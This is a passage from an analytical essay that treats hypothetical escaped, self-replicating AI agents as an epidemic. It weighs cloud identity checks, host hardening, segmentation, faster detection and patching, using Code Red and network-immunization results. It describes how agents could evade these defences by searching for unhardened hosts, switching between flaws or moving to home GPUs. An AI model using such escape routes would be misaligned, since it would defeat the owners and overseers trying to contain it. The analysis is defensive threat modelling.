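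The rule would burden small sellers most. The proposal estimates that it would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services, and 99% of those resellers have 500 employees or fewer. The bureau expects an operations manager to need about two weeks to design an identity-checking programme and between half a week and two weeks for each update. That is trivial for a large cloud company but not for a reseller with three employees. The proposal would let US resellers adopt their supplier's programme instead of writing their own.

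Egan and Heim instead argue that only a few very large customers would face detailed checks, at companies that can afford them. That is a good defence of a rule about training, but not of a rule about escaped agents, because a threshold that exempts small customers also exempts anyone who rents one server. Students, hobbyists and small firms rent the same machines that a copy would need, so a check that covers the copy has to cover them too.

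A rule aimed at escaped agents could still be narrower than the Commerce proposal in another way, by checking only customers who rent GPUs with enough memory to host a large model. The proposal covers almost every kind of rented computing, including services that deliver web pages or relay traffic, and most of those machines couldn't run such a model. The narrower rule would spare the many customers who rent only ordinary servers. Agents could still rent dependent machines without a check, but not the hosts those machines need. Lawmakers would have to lower the memory threshold as smaller models became more capable, which would bring more customers under the rule each time.

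## Judging whether host hardening works like vaccination

Identity checks can't protect the machines that agents break into, which run 3,450 of the 5,450 copies in the middle estimate. Owners can protect these machines by hardening them, which includes installing patches (updates that fix security flaws), closing services that don't need to face the internet, revoking passwords and keys, dividing networks into segments, and looking for intruders.

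Hardening has the opposite gap. It does nothing about the 2,000 copies on rented servers, except where agents rent through a hijacked account.

### Where each measure enters the model

Patching, closing services and revoking credentials work like vaccination, because they take a host out of the pool. Segmentation leaves the host's flaws in place but limits which machines an intruder can reach from it, so it lowers b, the number of new copies that each copy sets up per day. Detection raises the removal rate, g.

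The table applies each measure to the 2,250 seizable hosts in the middle estimate. Each seized host leads to 0.3 new ones a day, and defenders shut down 7% of seized hosts a day, so R0 is 4.3 and the vaccination threshold is 77%.

| Measure | Change in the model | Ceiling with random attempts | Ceiling with perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,725 hosts | 2,250 hosts |
| Patching, closing services or revoking credentials fully protects half the hosts | v = 50% | 600 | 1,125 |
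| Segmentation halves the rate of new copies | b falls to 0.15 | 1,200 | 2,250 |
| Defenders find copies twice as fast | g rises to 14% | 1,200 | 2,250 |

Vaccination looks best in both columns of the table, but the table doesn't show that faster detection can end the population however well agents search for targets. With perfect search, protecting hosts can do this only if it covers every host. Detection ends the population if g rises above b. In the middle case, this would happen if the median time to find an intruder fell from 10 days to 2.3. The 2.3-day figure depends on an invented value of b. If each copy set up only 0.1 others a day, a median of seven days would be enough.

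Revoking credentials also limits contact. Guan and colleagues found that their worm's attacks on passwords and keys depended on having already collected the right ones, usually from another machine on the network. An owner who revokes every credential stored on a seized machine therefore protects other machines too.

Segmentation may slow an AI agent less than the table assumes. In Guan and colleagues' test network, an agent on any machine could reach the other 32. If it could reach only ten, it would still be busy for days, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. But it would run out of targets sooner, and if all the GPU servers were in a different segment, it would find no new host.

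### What Code Red showed about patching

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, left a detailed record of how quickly machine owners act. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* traced the worm through the traffic that infected machines sent to unused internet addresses. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June, but 23 days later, on 19 July, the worm infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute.

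An earlier version had spread slowly the week before because every machine it infected tried the same addresses in the same order, so most attempts reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. The version of 19 July was nearly identical, except that each machine tried its own random addresses. Both versions exploited the same flaw in the same pool of vulnerable machines, so b depended heavily on how the worm searched.

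The worm was programmed to stop spreading at the end of that day and resume on 1 August. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether their owners had patched them. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day until the end of July, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. After the worm resumed, the share doubled from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

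The outbreak on 1 August reached about 275,000 addresses in a day. If the worm had reinfected every machine still unpatched and no patched ones, the total would have been about 244,000. Patching therefore seems to have protected the patched machines and hardly any others.

The model predicts this for such a fast worm. Moore and colleagues compare their data with a growth curve in which each infected machine initially infects about 1.6 others an hour. If owners took a day to clean a machine, R0 would be about 38 and the vaccination threshold 97%, so patching a third of machines would fall far short.

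Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory but did not vaccinate the machine, because the flaw remained. On 19 July the worm was so widespread that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

### How quickly defenders have to react

Two years later, in *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked whether defenders could contain such a worm by blocking its traffic. They expected patches to come too late, because a supplier needs days to write and test one, and most owners had taken 16 days to fix the Code Red flaw. Network equipment, however, could block traffic automatically.

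"Internet Quarantine" simulated a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, and counted it as contained if it infected no more than 1% of them in 24 hours. If the whole internet took part, defenders could contain the worm by blocking each infected machine's address within 20 minutes of its infection. They had two hours if they instead blocked traffic containing the worm's code.

The 20-minute limit is about how long an infected machine took, on average, to find a vulnerable one at ten attempts a second across 4.3 billion addresses. Defenders who blocked infected machines sooner than that kept the reproduction number below 1. In the middle estimate, the equivalent limit for agents is 3.3 days, the average time a copy takes to set up another. Guan and colleagues' worm was similarly slow, although they expect such worms to speed up as models run faster.

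Partial participation worked much less well in the simulations. When three-quarters of customer networks blocked a worm at their borders with a reaction time of two hours, it could still infect over 25% of vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers blocked it instead, it infected under 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers. But if the worm made 100 attempts a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted.

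Blocking a worm's code also works only if the code stays the same. Moore and colleagues note that if every infected machine sent out a different version, defenders would again have to block addresses one at a time. An AI agent that plans a new attack for each target poses the same problem, so the shorter time limit probably applies.

### Protecting the best-connected machines first

The providers' success reflects a more general result about networks. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) studies infections that spread between linked machines and can reinfect machines that have recovered. It compares networks where all machines have a similar number of links with scale-free networks, where most have few links and a small number have very many.

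An infection persists in their model if this quantity is above 1:

λ × (average of k²) / (average of k)

Here k is a machine's number of links, and λ is the rate at which the infection crosses one link divided by the rate at which machines recover. k is squared because a machine with many links is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more machines. A few very well-connected machines can therefore sustain an infection that would die out among the rest.

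If 990 machines have four links each, ten have 200 each, and λ is 0.25, the quantity is about 17. Random protection would have to cover 94% of the machines to bring it below 1. Protecting only the ten best-connected machines brings it to about 0.75, because this also removes a third of the other machines' links.

In the largest scale-free networks, random protection stops an infection only if it reaches practically every machine. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani estimated from simulations that, at a spreading rate (λ) of 0.25, protecting the best-connected 16% would be enough. Their approximate formula gives 7%, so it is more certain that targeting helps than how much it helps. On a real map of 6,313 internet nodes, protecting a random quarter of them cut the infection by less than half.

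In the network where machines had similar numbers of links, random and targeted protection both needed about 38.5% coverage. A worm that tries internet addresses at random is close to this case, because it can reach any exposed machine from any other. The best-connected machines matter more inside organisations, where administrators' computers and login servers have access to many others. Many of those machines have no powerful GPU, so a programme that protected only possible hosts would leave them out.

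### Protecting GPU servers first

Defenders could also choose to protect the machines on which copies could run. If the five GPU machines in Guan and colleagues' test network (15% of the total) had been fully protected, a worm could still have spread to the others, but it would have had to run its model elsewhere.

On the middle estimate, hardening the GPUs that agents can reach could be fairly cheap, even worldwide. The estimate is that agents can reach 90,000 of the 9 million data-centre GPUs with enough memory, and can break into 4,500 of those. Hardening GPUs at random would therefore protect, on average, one that agents could break into for every 2,000 hardened, compared with one for every 20 if only reachable GPUs were hardened. At a hypothetical $500 per GPU, hardening all the reachable ones would cost $45 million, while hardening all 9 million would cost $4.5 billion.

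Professionals run most data-centre GPUs, which favours this approach, but the 4,500 are the ones that agents could still break into after whatever work the professionals had done. Code Red exploited web server software, but among the victims that Moore and colleagues could identify, home and small-business connections far outnumbered working web servers. The number of infected machines also rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. People could just as easily forget a GPU workstation set up for one project.

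Defenders may also have trouble finding the reachable machines. Moore and colleagues counted 390 infected addresses in a range reserved for private networks, and suspected the worm had reached many more internal machines they couldn't see.

Even if data centres fixed every weakness, agents could still run on home PCs. Suppose that a million home PCs had a graphics card with enough memory for Qwen3.6-27B and that agents could seize 1% of them. If each PC were on for six hours a day, those 10,000 machines would provide as much running time as 2,500 permanent hosts, slightly more than the 2,250 in the middle estimate. These figures are invented, but they show how hardening only data centres could move the agent population to home PCs instead of ending it. Automatic updates would cost less than inspecting home PCs, but they don't fix weak passwords.

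### Many flaws act like many strains

A patch works well as a vaccine against an ordinary worm because the worm's author chose its attacks in advance. An AI agent that fails to exploit one flaw can try others, so protection against one flaw is like immunity to one strain of influenza, which may not prevent infection with another. Guan and colleagues raise this objection to relying on patches. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran across four servers, the agent used a different kind of flaw each time.

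Some weaknesses, such as default passwords, have no patch, so owners have to find and correct them themselves. Averaged across machines, Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control in 55% of attempts against these general weaknesses and in 52% of attempts against known software flaws, which suppliers can fix.

The more flaws a server has, the more reliably its owner has to fix each one. Suppose each server has five flaws that agents could use, and its owner has a 90% chance of fixing each. If the chances are independent, only 59% of servers would have none of the five left. To protect 77%, the threshold in the middle case, owners would have to fix each flaw about 95% of the time. In practice, an owner who fixes one flaw is more likely to fix the others, so fully protected servers would be more common than in this calculation.

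Owners could use the same kind of AI to find their own weaknesses before an escaped agent does. The experiment gives some support for this, because the worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but took full control in only 44%, mostly because it made mistakes in the attack. An owner who ran a similar agent would benefit from every correct identification, even if the attack failed. Guan and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, along with automatic checks that patches work, but they didn't measure how much either would reduce the worm's spread.

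Finding flaws faster helps only if people can fix them faster. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says AI-generated reports of flaws are overwhelming the people who assess them, and that the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including that of the open-source project cURL. It also cites a finding that the typical organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than before.

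### How long machines stay unpatched in 2026

That finding comes from the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Most flaws on the list were not fully fixed in that period, so the 43-day median probably covers only those that were. If so, it underestimates how long it takes for half of all vulnerable machines to become safe.

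Weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took even longer to fix. Help Net Security reports that half of those Verizon found at outside suppliers with access to a company's systems took nearly eight months. In Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), exploited software flaws account for 31% of incidents and misused credentials for 13%. Perfect patching and credential control would therefore have closed the attackers' initial route in fewer than half of incidents.

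Attackers are faster than this. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) says they can now compromise systems within hours instead of months, and the Center for Internet Security writes that attacks increasingly begin before a patch exists. ThaiCERT's headline links the 31% to AI, but that figure covers all exploited flaws, whether or not attackers used AI. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest models, so the gap between attack and repair was already wide before those models could affect it.

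At the middle case's rates, a population starting from a single seized host would double every three days and reach half its ceiling after about 32 days. If owners took 43 days to patch, most would act too late to prevent the early growth. A patch also doesn't remove a copy already on the machine.

The next table converts patching time into vaccination coverage, measured as the average share of servers with no open flaw, assuming that new flaws appear at random and each stays open for the same time.

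| Time each flaw stays open | 4 usable flaws a year | 12 usable flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 62% | 24% |
| 14 days | 86% | 63% |
| 3 days | 97% | 91% |

If agents could exploit four flaws a year, owners would have to fix each within about 24 days to protect 77% of servers. If agents learned to exploit 12 a year, owners would have to fix each one three times as fast, within about eight days, to protect the same share.

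Coverage swings widely around its average. When researchers disclose a flaw in widely used software, thousands of servers become vulnerable on the same day, as they did before Code Red. Agents could then spread quickly before owners responded, even if average coverage for the year was above the threshold.

### A hardening programme with leaks

Suppose owners harden 80% of the 2,250 hosts, and hardening blocks 70% of attempts on each. If attempts hit hosts at random, the reproduction number falls from 4.3 to 1.9 and the population survives. It would survive even if every host were hardened, because the safeguard would have to block at least 77% of attempts, not 70%, to end it. The next table shows hardening combined with the segmentation and detection measures from the start of the section.

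| Measures | Ceiling with random attempts | Ceiling with directed search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,725 hosts | 2,250 hosts |
| Hardening | about 890 | nearly 2,250 |
| Detection twice as fast | 1,200 | 2,250 |
| Hardening and faster detection | 0 | about 880 |
| Hardening, faster detection and segmentation | 0 | about 460 |

With random attempts, hardening and faster detection together eliminate a population that neither could eliminate alone. With directed search, hardening alone does little, because copies last long enough to keep trying until they break into a protected host. Faster detection leaves them less time to try. Even with all three measures, agents would still fill the 450 hosts that nobody hardened, so those hosts deserve attention before owners improve the protection of the rest.

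The example assumes that attempts on a hardened host succeed or fail independently. If hardening instead blocked every attempt on 70% of the hosts it covered and none on the others, the ceiling with random attempts would be 465 hosts, not 890. For agents that can try many different flaws, the ceiling is probably closer to 890.

### Who pays for protection

An owner who patches a server pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for the cost of Code Red and its later strains, or about $7,200 for each machine infected on 19 July. If hardening a server costs $500 and removes a 5% chance of a loss that size, it saves the owner $360 on average, so the owner has no financial reason to do it. But early in an outbreak with an R0 of 4.3, each seized host leads directly to the seizure of about four others, so hardening would also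 save other owners up to about $1,540. Hardening would be worth doing if the owners could share the cost.

Vaccination has the same problem, because as more people get vaccinated, the risk to everyone else falls, and so does their reason to get vaccinated. In their patching survey, Moore and colleagues found that many owners waited to patch their machines until the worm was spreading again, which fits this pattern. They concluded that it seems to take a global catastrophe to make people respond to a known threat.

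How much one owner's hardening protects others depends on how agents search. If agents pick targets at random, they waste attempts on hardened servers, and everyone is safer. If they can tell which servers are vulnerable, they skip the hardened ones, and the other owners are just as likely to lose their servers as before.

Owners of GPU servers have a stronger reason to protect them than the owners of most computers infected by Code Red did. An A100 rents for about $47 a day, so a company that needs the GPU for its own work or rents it out loses money as soon as an agent occupies it. Owners of idle GPUs lose little beyond the cost of electricity.

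Companies that connect or host many machines can act for owners who don't. During Code Red, some internet providers temporarily blocked the traffic that carried the worm and quickly notified customers whose machines were spreading it. A cloud company could refuse to expose a customer's GPU server to the internet until the customer changed the default password. But it would have to pay for support calls and would lose customers to less strict competitors, so cloud companies might also do too little unless a law or an insurer required them to do more.
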